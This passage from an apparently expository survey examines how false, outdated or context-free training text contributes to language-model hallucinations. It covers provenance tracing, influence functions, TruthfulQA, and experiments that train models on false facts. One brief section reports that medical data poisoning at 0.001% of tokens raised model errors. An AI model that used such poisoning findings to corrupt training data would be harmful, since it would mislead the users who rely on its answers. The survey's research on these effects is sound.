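The taxonomy describes when errors occur, but it matters just as much whether they agree with one another. *Random errors* vary from document to document, while *systematic errors* repeat the same false statement or apply the same false rule. In the bridge example, the right year stayed the most probable when the wrong pages all named different years. More generally, suppose a question has $K$ possible answers and a share $p_e$ of documents get it wrong. If the errors are spread evenly, each wrong answer appears in a share $p_e/(K-1)$ of documents, and the truth is still the most common answer as long as

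$$1 - p_e > \frac{p_e}{K-1}, \quad\text{or}\quad p_e < \frac{K-1}{K}$$

With 365 possible birthdays and errors spread evenly across the wrong dates, the true date remains the most common until more than 99.7% of documents are wrong. If all the errors name the same date, the true date stops being the most common when 50% of documents are wrong.

Typing errors are mostly random, while misconceptions are systematic. Stale facts are also usually systematic, because pages from the same period tend to contain the same outdated answer. Fiction can be either, because the claim that vampires fear garlic appears in thousands of stories, but most invented characters appear in only one.

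Copying turns random errors into systematic ones. RFC 1534, a document that sets an Internet standard, gives the number of a message option as 51 instead of 53. This may have begun as one person's slip, but Gracia found copies of the wrong passage on web pages collected more than a month after someone reported the error. Frénay and Verleysen limit their survey of label noise to errors that are independent and not malicious. Web text contains both copied errors and deliberate misinformation, so results from research on label noise may not apply to it.

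Iwamoto and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that random slips seldom become hallucinations. Confused characters, wrong units and numbers with too many or too few digits made up 49 of their 234 newspaper corrections, or 21%. They found only one such error among 620 false answers from two hallucination benchmarks. This evidence is weak, though, because 375 of the answers came from a benchmark whose makers had deliberately induced the errors.

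### True statements that mislead

Noisy data also include true statements that have lost their context. Wikipedia's article on the gunmaker John Browning mentions a half-brother, Jonathan, born in 1859. On its own, the sentence "Jonathan Browning was born in 1859" looks false, because the Jonathan Browning with his own article is their father, who was born in 1805. Other statements are missing the date when they were true.

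In such cases the label is correct but the input lacks something the reader needs, so they are closer to what Frénay and Verleysen call feature noise (errors in the input) than to label noise. Fact-checkers who see the whole page will accept the statement about Jonathan Browning, while those who see only the sentence may reject it, so the estimated number of false statements depends on how much context the fact-checkers have. Even the whole page may not be enough: "A trial found that the drug works" is still true after a journal retracts the trial, but it misleads a reader who has not seen the retraction.

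## Tracing false answers back to training documents

To find out how many of the false statements in its training text a model repeats, researchers collect the model's false answers and search the text for them. Ravichander and colleagues did this for *HALoGEN*, which gave 14 models 10,923 prompts across nine tasks and collected about 150,000 responses.

Software first splits each response into single claims, since one paragraph can contain both true and false ones. It then checks each claim against a reference, such as the official index of packages for the programming language Python. For a selection of the claims that fail, the researchers search a training corpus for the true version and the false version, and sort the errors into three types:

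- **Type A:** the correct fact was in the corpus, but the model still got it wrong.
- **Type B:** the false statement was in the corpus, or a true statement was there that misleads out of context.
- **Type C:** neither version was there.

An error can be both type A and type B. If a model says that Barack Obama was born in Kenya, the corpus may contain both news reports that give his real birthplace, Hawaii, and conspiracy websites that give the false one. Noisy data could explain only type B errors, so the provenance share is their share of all errors.

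### Different tasks, different sources

Ravichander and colleagues had to define for each task what counted as a source for the falsehood, and their definitions were much looser for some tasks than for others.

| Task | What counted as a possible source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Importing software packages | The package's name is in the corpus | 38% to 72% of invented packages, depending on the model |
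| Describing meetings that never happened | Both people's names are in one document | Very few |
| Naming a senator's college | A document supports the wrong college | The correct college was usually in the corpus |
| Simplifying a text | The added term is in the corpus | 65% of 49 cases |

For the software task, the models wrote Python programs to solve problems from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. A package counted as invented if the official index did not list it. OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, invented 73 different packages, and 28 of the names were in the corpus. Llama-3-70B invented 29, and 21 of those names were in the corpus.

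Llama-3-70B has a higher percentage of names with a possible source than OLMo, although it produced fewer such names (21 against 28). Its percentage is higher because it produced far fewer names without a possible source (8 against 45). A better model can therefore have a higher percentage simply because it makes fewer errors of other kinds.

The prompts asked about meetings between two people whose lives did not overlap. One asked about the famous meeting between Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt, who died 25 years before Nietzsche was born. The researchers took 100 false accounts from each of three models and found that the two names rarely appeared in the same document. A document can contain both names without describing a meeting, so probably even fewer were sources for the false accounts. In these cases the falsehood came from the prompt, and the models repeated it.

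The senator task was to say whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college. The correct answer was always no, but the models often said yes and named someone. Ravichander and colleagues examined 500 of these errors and found that the senator's real college was usually in the corpus. Searching the corpus cannot show whether the model never learned the fact or stored it but failed to retrieve it.

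Summaries are different because the prompt supplies the text that the answer should follow. Of 100 false statements in summaries by the better models, 83 misrepresented the article and 17 added an outside claim. OLMo wrote 11 of those 17. The researchers then looked at 50 more of OLMo's errors. For each added claim that they could look up, they read ten relevant training documents, and they found no support for any of these claims.

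Averaging these results into a single share of false answers traced to training documents would not mean much, because the average would depend on which tasks the researchers chose. The share would be around half on a benchmark made up only of software packages and near zero on one made up only of impossible meetings.

### When a match is not a false statement

The software figures are the strongest evidence for noisy data in *HALoGEN*, but many of the matching documents contained no error. Ravichander and colleagues read the documents for five packages from each model. Some names referred to a file in the programmer's own project, so a line that imports `my_class` would have worked on that programmer's computer. Others were packages that have since been deprecated, parts of a larger package, or names from programs in another language.

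In some cases the package exists in the index under another name. For example, Python programs import the Django REST framework as `rest_framework`, but the index lists it as `djangorestframework`. The checker marked `rest_framework` as a hallucination, although a program that imports it can be correct. These grading errors have nothing to do with noise in the corpus.

Local file names and deprecated packages still count as noisy data, because they are out of context or out of date. But deleting every false page from the corpus would remove almost none of them. Some matches may also be coincidences, since one invented package was called `container`, a word that appears in any large corpus.

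Another problem is that OLMo was the only model in the software test with published training data, a collection called Dolma. For the Llama models the researchers instead searched C4, a filtered web crawl, and for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 they searched OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. C4 has about 0.15 trillion tokens and Dolma 2.3 trillion, according to *Diagnosing our datasets* (Jia, Sontag and Agrawal, 2025). A search of C4 could easily miss a falsehood that was in Llama's training data, and may find one that was not.

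The counts are also small, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 54% to 85% for Llama-3-70B's 72% and about 28% to 50% for OLMo's 38%. Ravichander and colleagues leave it to future work to determine whether the matching documents caused the errors.

### Searching all of a model's training data

Researchers studying fully open models can search the actual training data instead of a substitute corpus. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that compares an answer from OLMo 2, a later model in the same family, with all of the model's training data. For the largest version, that data contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, including the post-training datasets.

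The tool looks for the longest passages in the answer that also appear word for word in the training data. To make this fast, the developers sorted every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that follows it, so the program can look up a phrase like a word in a dictionary. It keeps the passages least likely to match by chance, which tend to be long and contain rare words. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each passage and ranks them by how many important words they share with the prompt and the answer. Tracing an average answer of about 450 tokens takes less than five seconds.

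OLMoTrace, which finds exact matches between a model's output and its training data, can help users check a particular claim. When OLMo generated the claim that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, the tool found the same words in the training data, and a user could open the source and judge its reliability. But exact matching misses paraphrases and can make a false sentence look well supported. If a model generated "The Eiffel Tower was built for the 1962 World's Fair," one document might contain the first four words and another the rest, and both documents could be accurate. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn users not to treat the matches as causes of the answer, or even as evidence for it. They present case studies and do not estimate what share of OLMo 2's hallucinations has a false source.

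Some falsehoods are not in any published dataset because the model generated them. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) reports that models, including Olmo 3 7B, become more likely to repeat false answers that they generated earlier in post-training. A search of the pretraining corpus would find no source for these errors, even though the model learned them during training.

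### Estimating influence

Instead of looking for matching words, researchers can estimate which documents affected the answer. An *influence function* approximates what would happen if developers removed one training text and trained the model again:

$$\mathcal{I}(z,z') = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z')^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z)$$

Here $z$ is the training text, $z'$ is the answer, $\theta$ is the model's weights and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. Each gradient $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$ describes how small changes to the weights would change the loss on that text. The matrix $H$ corrects for the curvature of the loss, which is how quickly the gradients change as the weights change. A high score means that adjusting the weights to make $z$ more probable also tends to make $z'$ more probable. For a large language model, $H$ is far too big to compute, so researchers use approximations.

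In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) checked these estimates by retraining models. They trained a small model on Wikipedia and tested it on facts such as the capital of Poland. Then they removed the sentences that mentioned both parts of a fact the model had learned (Warsaw and Poland), along with many sentences that mentioned only one, and trained a second model on the rest.

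Removing the evidence had surprisingly little effect, lowering accuracy from 20.5% to 17.3% on 3,221 facts for which Wikipedia offered reasonable support. The second model lost 261 facts that the first had learned, but it also gained some. For example, a model that had wrongly chosen Warsaw as the capital of the Czech Republic might choose Prague once Warsaw was removed. Some of the evidence also probably remained, because the filter could miss unusual names and kept sentences that mentioned only a very common one, such as France.

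Of the ten sentences with the highest influence scores for each fact that did depend on the removed sentences, only 19% mentioned both parts of the fact, while 66% mentioned just one. A sentence about Paris that never mentions France could apparently make a model more likely to answer "Paris" when asked for the French capital.

These experiments concern correct answers, but accurate text could produce false ones in the same way, as with the red and blue shoes in *PretrainRL*. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes research on a similar mechanism, in which a misleading association between sequences of words outweighs the correct one. A search for false statements would find no source for such an error. In other cases, the search could find a false page whose removal would change nothing, because other text leads the model to the same answer. In both situations, the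 provenance share would differ from the attributable share.

Influence functions do not yet reliably measure the share of hallucination attributable to noisy training data either. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting data. Keyword search outperforms gradient-based methods on some benchmarks and does worse on others, according to *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026). At least some of this conflict comes from the choice of test. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) point out in *DATE-LM* that earlier tests favoured keyword search because the facts and their supporting documents used the same words. They paraphrased the text to remove this advantage and found that no single method was consistently best across all their tasks. Sindlinger and colleagues used small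 models and trained each one only once, so their percentages may not apply to current systems.

### Imitative falsehoods

Popular misconceptions are the errors most likely to come from false text. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) calls these errors imitative falsehoods and contrasts them with GPT-3's answer of 14,812 to 1,241 × 123, which is 152,643. Few people would have written that wrong answer, so the model had not learned multiplication well enough.

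TruthfulQA contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. The best model tested, a version of GPT-3, was truthful on 58% of them, compared with 94% for a person. Larger models were generally less truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered that a mirror is a piece of glass, while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

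The larger models' false answers might have come from trouble with the way the questions were written rather than from imitation, so Lin and colleagues also tried questions with the same syntax that did not involve misconceptions. Larger models did better than smaller ones on these. This is fairly good evidence that the larger models had learned more of the misconceptions in their training text, although the researchers did not search that text for sources.

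The 42% error rate is weak evidence of how common imitative falsehoods are among all hallucinations, because the researchers designed every question to provoke one. They also tested some of their questions on GPT-3 and discarded those it consistently got right, which left 437 of the questions in the final set.

*New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, by the benchmark's creators, reports that larger models now seem to do better on it rather than worse, even among base models. The paper introduces a version in which the model chooses between one true and one false answer, and describes Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, as probably close to human performance. Base models still did considerably worse than chat models of similar general ability, so post-training seems to account for part of the progress.

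One possible reason base models improve, even though pretraining rewards them for predicting what people write, is that most writing about a well-known misconception rejects it or merely discusses it. Jia and colleagues counted documents about 12 disputed medical claims and found that 31% of those in Dolma on vaccines and autism supported the false link. A model that accurately reflected those documents would usually not endorse the link. Newer corpora may also include discussions of the *TruthfulQA* questions, which have been public since 2021.

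The multiple-choice scores should be treated with some caution, because *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. The two-answer version was a response to this problem, but *Judging by the cover* found that six surface features, including an answer's length and its number of negations, still help identify the true answers.

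Tests in which models write their own answers avoid these shortcuts. In *Geometric Metrics and LLMs* (2025), an automatic judge rated 70% of the *TruthfulQA* answers from an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 as truthful. The same model answered 4% of questions correctly on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall. The scores are not directly comparable, because "I don't know" counts as truthful on *TruthfulQA* but not as correct on SimpleQA. Still, this model seems to have been much worse at recalling facts than at resisting misconceptions.

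### False claims from web search

Chatbots still repeat misinformation, but many now search the web, so the source may be a page they found after the user asked the question. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several chatbots about claims that had recently begun to circulate online and reported 39 major errors over five months.

The dates rule out training data as the source of some of these claims. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro misidentified a video of a September 2025 march as one from May 2026. Google released both models in 2025, so their pretraining data could not have described the later march. The claim must have come from the question or from a web search. Some other answers linked to fake news pages or to articles that Full Fact published afterwards, which suggests that those chatbots were searching the web.

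Many of the errors concerned pictures and videos. ChatGPT and two Gemini models accepted a fake image of the Earth behind a moon crater as genuine, which may reflect poor detection of fakes rather than faulty training data. Outdated training text plausibly caused at least one error. Grok denied that Zohran Mamdani was the mayor of New York, an office he took up in January 2026.

Full Fact's *Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information about images* reports that Google's AI overviews repeated false claims about four images. A Google spokesperson confirmed that the errors came from search, which had returned pages and posts that combined a matching picture with false information. The overviews then used that information.

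NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, found a broader increase in false answers after chatbots gained access to the web. The Decoder reported that the share of prompts on which ten leading chatbots repeated false claims about the news rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025. Over the same period, the share of prompts they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) mentions both web access and the drop in refusals as causes. Among the prompts that the chatbots answered, the error rate rose from about 26% to 35%, so roughly half of the overall increase came from answering more often.

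Established topics seem to cause fewer problems than breaking news. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* asked leading models the same 22 questions about subjects such as voter ID and asylum support every day for ten weeks. None of the models repeated the central misinformation about the more sensitive subjects, but they sometimes presented outdated information as current. The outdated information could come from old training text or from an old web page. Asking the same questions with web search off would help to distinguish the two.

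## Training models on known amounts of false data

A false answer can match a page in the training data without being caused by it, so researchers have to change the data to establish causes. They train two models on corpora that differ only in whether certain statements are true, then compare the models' answers.

Any further training changes a model, so a study has to separate the effect of false data from the effect of the training itself. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) further trained a pretrained model with 9 billion parameters (the weights inside the network) on text that included a false claim about a capital city. Its accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell by 4.4 percentage points. A second copy trained on the same text with the true capital lost almost as much, so most of the drop did not come from the false claim. The remaining 0.3-point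 difference could easily be chance.

### What the training objective predicts

Cross-entropy loss is lowest when a model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training text. How often such a model states a falsehood depends on the decoding method.

Suppose each mention of a fact has a 20% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, and the wrong mentions all give the same wrong answer. Sampling at a temperature of 1 repeats the error 20% of the time on average, whether the corpus mentions the fact once or a thousand times. Greedy decoding works like a majority vote among the mentions. With one mention, the vote fails 20% of the time. With three, it fails if two or three of them are wrong:

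$$3 \times 0.2^2 \times 0.8 + 0.2^3 = 0.104$$

In general, for an odd number of mentions $n$ and a chance of error $p$, the vote fails with probability

$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

For nine mentions and $p = 0.2$, this is 2.0%. The next table adds cases where every wrong mention gives a different answer and cases where 60% of mentions are wrong. If several answers tie for first place, the calculation picks one at random.

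| Chance that a mention is wrong | Wrong answers | Vote fails with 1 mention | With 3 | With 9 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | All the same | 20% | 10.4% | 2.0% |
| 20% | All different | 20% | 7.2% | 0.002% |
| 60% | All the same | 60% | 64.8% | 73.3% |
| 60% | All different | 60% | 50.4% | 6.4% |

Errors that differ from one another hardly matter once a fact has several mentions, even if most of the mentions are wrong. Errors that repeat the same false answer also do little harm when they make up less than 50% of mentions, but above 50% more data makes the result worse, because the false answer becomes more likely to win the vote.

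At a given error rate below 50%, noise does the most harm to facts with few mentions. A model is also most likely to get these facts wrong for lack of data, so the two causes are hard to separate. Copying increases the harm from noise. If nine pages all copied a fact from one source, they count as a single mention, and a majority vote among them is wrong 20% of the time instead of 2%.

Chatbots often use a temperature between these extremes. If a fact has many mentions and the model's probabilities are close to 0.8 for the true answer and 0.2 for the false one, a temperature of 0.5 reduces the chance of the false answer to about 6%.

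*Transcendence* (2024) proves that if a source gives a random answer some of the time and a correct one otherwise, a model trained on its output will be more accurate than the source when sampled at a sufficiently low temperature.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) invented a world of fictional people and places, so that the model they trained could not have learned about it beforehand. They simulated 100 writers, each of whom had the right answer for 20% of the facts about this world and a randomly chosen wrong answer for the rest. They then trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on paragraphs by all the writers. With greedy decoding, the model completed more than 80% of the facts correctly. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to the writers' 20%.

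The number of writers mattered because each writer repeated the same mistakes across paragraphs. With only a few writers, a wrong answer could appear as often as the right one, however many paragraphs the model was trained on. Abreu and colleagues also point out that real non-experts often share misconceptions, so the most common answer will not always be right. People may write more about subjects they know, which gives some protection even then. In a second experiment, the model could be highly accurate if the simulated writers mostly kept to their areas of expertise, even though each knew only a small part of the whole.

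### Label noise in image classifiers

Earlier research on image classifiers reached similar conclusions. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every label in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a random one. A standard network still learned to reproduce all the training labels, but its accuracy on new photographs was 9.8%, about the same as guessing. On ImageNet, which is much larger and has 1,000 classes, another network learned about 95% of more than a million random labels.

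Neural networks can therefore memorise errors that follow no pattern. But these networks were trained on the same wrong labels many times, whereas a language model may encounter most web pages only once or a few times during pretraining. It therefore has much less opportunity to memorise an error that appears on a single page.

Networks learn real patterns faster than they learn noise. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) randomised between 20% and 80% of the training labels. Accuracy on new images peaked before the network had fitted most of its training labels, then fell as it memorised the wrong ones. Some noise-robust training methods exploit this order.

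A network's tendency to learn correct labels before memorising wrong ones depends on the correctly labelled examples having something in common. Photographs of dogs resemble one another, so a network can learn what a dog looks like before it memorises which dogs the annotators called cats. A private person's birthday follows no such pattern, so there is no obvious reason for a model to learn the right date before a wrong one.

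In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues added 100 randomly labelled copies of each correctly labelled image in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. About ten of those 100 labels were right by chance, so about 11 of every 101 labels were correct, compared with 10.1 if all the labels had been random. A network trained on this data still classified 91% of new digits correctly.

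They also tested errors that favoured particular wrong digits, with 20 noisy labels for each clean one. Accuracy stayed high until the most common wrong label was nearly as frequent as the correct one, as the voting model predicts.

This tolerance required plenty of correct examples. To reach 90% accuracy, the network needed about 2,000 clean labels when there were 10 noisy labels for each, and about 10,000 when there were 50. Rolnick and colleagues found that losing correct examples did more damage than adding wrong ones. For language models, this would again make rare facts more vulnerable, because a model can learn when a particular bridge opened only from the pages that mention it, while an image classifier can learn what a 7 looks like from thousands of images.

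### True and false solutions to the same problems

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* has the most careful comparison of random and systematic errors in language model training data. Its main corpora contain 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a false one. In one corpus the errors are random, and in another they follow a consistent false rule, such as expanding $a(b+c)$ to $ab + c$ instead of $ab + ac$.

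The score is the probability the model assigns to the correct solution, divided by the total probability it assigns to that solution and every false solution the error generator could have produced. A model that copied the frequencies in its training data would therefore get a neutral 50%.

| Parameters | Correct share, random errors | Correct share, consistent false rule |
|---|---:|---:|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% |
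| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% |

With random errors, the largest of these models gave the false solutions 41% of the probability, modestly less than their 50% share of the data. On a second corpus, made with a different generator, a model of the same size gave the correct solution 59.4%, almost the same result. On that corpus, models favored the correct solution from 12 million parameters upwards.

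The figures for the smallest models are low because these models had not learned the mathematics well and spread probability over answers that appeared nowhere in the corpus, not because they favoured falsehoods. In a related experiment with no false solutions in the training data, a model with 3.5 million parameters still assigned only 64% of the probability to the correct answer, compared with 99.7% for one with 86 million.

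When the false rule was consistent, the truth had no advantage at any size. The results were slightly below 50% because the false solutions were a little shorter, and shorter texts tend to have higher probabilities. In comparisons of equal-length solutions, the results ranged from 46.7% to 49.3%.

Frequency mattered a great deal for consistent errors. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the models gave the false solution a higher probability in 72% of comparisons, and when 80% did, in 90%. With random errors, adding more of them raised the false solutions' share of the probability more slowly than their share of the data:

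| Random errors per correct solution | False share of the data | False share of the model's probability |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 50% | 44% |
| 2 | 67% | 55% |
| 4 | 80% | 64% |

These results are for the 86-million-parameter model on a slightly different set of problems, so the first row shows 44% instead of 41%.

In the paper, the models also wrote their own solutions with greedy decoding. At 86 million parameters, the model trained on random errors solved 52.8% of 500 test problems, while the one trained on a false rule solved 35.5%. Both were trained on equal numbers of true and false solutions, so the pattern of the errors made a difference of 17 percentage points, at least for these problems and this decoding method. The voting effect may explain part of this gap, since random errors divide the false probability among many answers.

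#### Withdrawn claims and a better control

The current version of the paper withdraws an earlier version's argument that training favours the truth more strongly when the false system takes more information to describe. When the number of false rules for each type of problem rose from one to two, the correct solution was more probable than a false one in 79% of comparisons, up from 47%. But its share of the total probability barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%, which is why the argument was withdrawn. The second rule had split the probability of a false answer between two answers, making each easier to beat.

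A second experiment, which used a single false rule that stored between 1 and 64 constants, failed for a similar reason. As the rule became more complicated, the correct answer's share rose from 55.6% to 71.8% when measured against the one false answer in the corpus, but fell from 55.6% to 51.3% when measured against all the answers the rule could have produced. The paper also withdraws its claims that the preference for truth appears at every size and that consistent errors have an advantage over it.

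The single-constant version is a consistent false rule, yet the correct answer still scored 55.6% against it, a result that remains unexplained. Some consistent errors are apparently at a disadvantage, but the paper does not establish which.

A better control keeps the set of scored false answers fixed, at about 17 or 18 per problem, and changes only the rule for selecting which of them appear in the corpus. In one version, the selection is random. In another, the last digit of a number in the problem determines how far off the answer is, a pattern that a model can learn. At 474 million parameters, the correct answer received 54.9% of the probability when the errors were random and 43.4% when they followed the pattern. The difference was similar in models of up to 3.08 billion parameters.

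This suggests that a false answer does more harm when the model can predict it from the question. But the models still assigned more probability to the correct answer than to the false answer in the corpus, with the correct answer getting 65% of their combined probability. Much of the probability outside these two answers was on other false answers, so the models may have become less sure of the truth without learning the false pattern especially well. The two corpora also contained different problems, which weakens the comparison.

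#### The Wikipedia test

Another experiment in the paper made the same contrast with 20,000 paragraphs from Wikipedia. One corpus mixed the originals with copies in which a program had replaced each name with a random name of the same kind. The other used consistent replacements, so that France always became Japan and Paris always became Tokyo. Models trained on equal numbers of original and consistently altered paragraphs gave the true version a higher probability in 46% to 49% of comparisons, so the true version again had no advantage.

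With random replacements the figure was about 70%, but the paper rightly draws no conclusion from it. A typical paragraph had eight names, which allowed so many false versions that adding up their probabilities is impossible. The same splitting of probability among these versions inflates the figure. Even paragraphs with a single name had about 2,800 alternatives, and a model trained only on true text gave the correct version 5.6% of the probability. The evidence that models partly discount random errors therefore comes from mathematics.

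### Why gibberish is a poor substitute for falsehood

Some web pages contain meaningless characters, often because software decoded the text wrongly. Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, trained models of GPT-2's size on web text mixed with random tokens. The loss on clean text rose by 0.2% when random tokens made up 5% of the data, and by about 1% when they made up 20%. With the simplest classifier, average accuracy on four text classification tasks was 71.3% for the model trained on 20% random tokens and 71.2% for the model trained on none.

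Ru and colleagues' finding about random noise does not show that a corpus could be one-fifth false without much harm. Their theoretical explanation assumes that meaningful text and gibberish never share the same opening. A model can then learn to predict more random tokens after a string of random tokens, and this need not affect its predictions after "The capital of Australia is". False statements violate the assumption because they can open with the same words as true ones.

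A page that says the capital of Australia is "Sydney" makes a model trained on it less likely to answer "Canberra", whereas random tokens would ideally leave that probability unchanged. The small increases in loss probably occurred because the models used some of their capacity and training time on the random tokens.

The overall loss would also be a poor measure of damage to a model's factual accuracy. Most tokens carry no factual claim, so a model could get many capital cities wrong with little change in its loss.

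### Adding false facts to a pretrained model

Pretraining a model from scratch is expensive, so in several experiments researchers continued training an existing one instead. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) did this with four Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They chose 52 well-established facts and paired each with one plausible false answer, such as Marseille for the capital of France. They wrote the true and false versions in many styles, from encyclopedia entries to forum posts, and varied the share of the text that was false.

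When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. The rate rose to 27% to 33% when half the statements were false, and to above 55% when at least 90% were. Typically, between a quarter and a third of the answers matched neither the true nor the false version, which helps explain why the rate peaked at about 64% even when all the new statements were false.

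This broadly matches what the voting model predicts for a shared error, except that the change was more gradual than a strict vote would produce. One reason may be that the mentions of Paris in the original pretraining still count. But common, concrete facts shifted more than specialised ones, which doesn't fit that explanation well, because the common facts presumably had more correct mentions in pretraining. For individual facts, the model's answer often stayed stable for a long time and then suddenly switched to the false one.

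#### Very small doses

Much smaller amounts of false text can also increase errors. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* reports that models trained with 0.001% of their training tokens replaced by medical misinformation were more likely to produce medical errors than models trained without it. Both groups did equally well on the standard medical benchmarks.

A tiny share of the whole corpus can be a large share of the text on one subject, which is what matters for a question about that subject. If a subject takes up 0.01% of a corpus, false text about it amounting to 0.001% of the corpus is about a tenth of what the model trains on for that subject. Deliberate misinformation also tends to repeat the same claims. The average error rate of a corpus is therefore a poor measure of the harm to any one subject, since a corpus with a low average can still contain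 a few subjects on which most of the text is wrong.

#### Errors that match no false statement

Tian and Rizoiu looked at what happens when a model has to use a false fact instead of just stating it. They trained eight models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each altered fact, and trained matching models on the true versions. When they directly compared the probabilities of the true and false capitals, the false one was higher in 96% to 100% of cases.

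They then used the models in a guessing game. A program shows eight cities and has to find the capital by asking the model seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of these four cities. The program follows a fixed rule, so a wrong guess can only come from the model's answers. Training on false data raised the rate at which the program chose the false capital by just 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points.

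For Gemma-2-9B, accuracy fell by 26.4 points, but choices of the false capital rose by only 10.3 points. In most of the extra errors, the model chose another city that no training sentence had named as the capital. Some of the model's answers fitted the true capital and others the false one, and together they could point to a third city. Such errors count towards the attributable share but not the provenance share.

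#### A real falsehood

Most of these experiments use invented errors, but Tian and Rizoiu also trained a model on real misinformation about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Facebook users had posted that 183 arsonists had been arrested in New South Wales. According to the police, 183 people faced legal action, but only 24 of them were charged over deliberately lit fires. The researchers added 100 passages based on the posts to a small body of other text, so that the passages made up 1.76% of the tokens. They trained other copies of the model on corrected versions of the posts or on neutral text.

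The researchers then asked the models for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. Models trained on the false posts generated false claims of arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 for models trained on the corrected posts and 1 of 36 for models trained on neutral text. Most of the false claims came in response to questions that did not mention arson.

These numbers allow a rare direct calculation of the attributable share. Correcting the posts would remove 12 of the 15 false assertions, or 80%, and replacing them with neutral text would remove 14, or 93%. That difference is too small to mean much, since the three models trained on the false posts varied from 2 to 8 false assertions in 12 answers. The share is high partly because the researchers chose one falsehood in advance and counted only that one. The experiment shows that a real false story can cause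 hallucinations in answers to ordinary questions, but not what fraction of all hallucinations have such a cause.

### From small experiments to large corpora

The mathematical models are tiny by current standards, and it is unclear how the results change with size. In image classification, larger networks tended to tolerate noise better. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, the advantage of the truth over random errors did not grow between 418 million and 3.08 billion parameters, staying at about 5 to 7 points. An older network design about the size of the smallest of these models showed hardly any advantage. Extrapolating from 3 billion parameters to the largest current models would be a guess.

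The finding about consistent errors seems more likely to carry over. It held at every size tested, on both mathematics and Wikipedia, with one exception among the false rules. It also follows from the training objective, which rewards predicting a repeated falsehood as much as predicting a repeated truth.

Random errors in training data are probably more harmful for many facts than they are for mathematics. Correct solutions to different math problems follow the same rules, so a model can learn those rules from one problem and apply them to the next. A model can learn a fact such as a birthday only from mentions of it, so the voting calculation is probably a better guide for such facts than the 59% figure.

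The error rates in these experiments are also much higher than the average rate in real text. Most of the mathematical corpora are at least half false, and the lowest error rate in the experiments by Churina and colleagues is 10%, whereas contradictions affect at least 3.3% of facts in Wikipedia. High error rates are realistic for popular misconceptions and outdated facts, but most facts are probably misstated far less often. Continued training may exaggerate the effect further, because the false statements are concentrated at the end of training, with little other text to offset them.

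Finally, real documents differ in how much they influence a model. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained models on texts that contradicted one another. The models learned faster from formal texts and texts with fewer spelling mistakes, and they tended to favour those texts' claims when there was a conflict. This preference was stronger in larger models. The researchers attribute it to whether a text shares features with the texts that agree with most of the data, and they could create new preferences by changing which features those texts had.

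Giving more weight to carefully written text could help or hurt a model's accuracy. If careful writing and accuracy go together, as they often do, a sloppy post with a false date counts for less than an encyclopedia entry with the right one. A simple count of false pages would then overstate their effect. But an outdated law on an official website is as formal as the current one, and a polished article can repeat a misconception.

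## Estimating the errors that error-free data would leave

Experiments with false training data show how much harm errors can do. To find the share of all hallucinations that these errors explain, we also need $H_{\text{clean}}$, the rate of false answers from a model whose training data contain no errors. Nobody has an error-free corpus large enough to train a modern chatbot, so researchers estimate this rate with mathematics and with small models trained on facts they control.

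### Counting what a corpus leaves out

A corpus can be entirely true and still omit most facts. Suppose a very small one contains ten mentions of birthdays. Four are of Albert Einstein's, three are of Marie Curie's, and a dentist, a mayor and a violinist have one each. How likely is it that the next mention from the same sources will be of somebody new's birthday?

Alan Turing devised a simple estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953. It is the share of mentions whose fact appears exactly once, here 3 out of 10, or 30%. This share is called the *singleton rate* or monofact rate, and the probability it estimates is called the *missing mass*.

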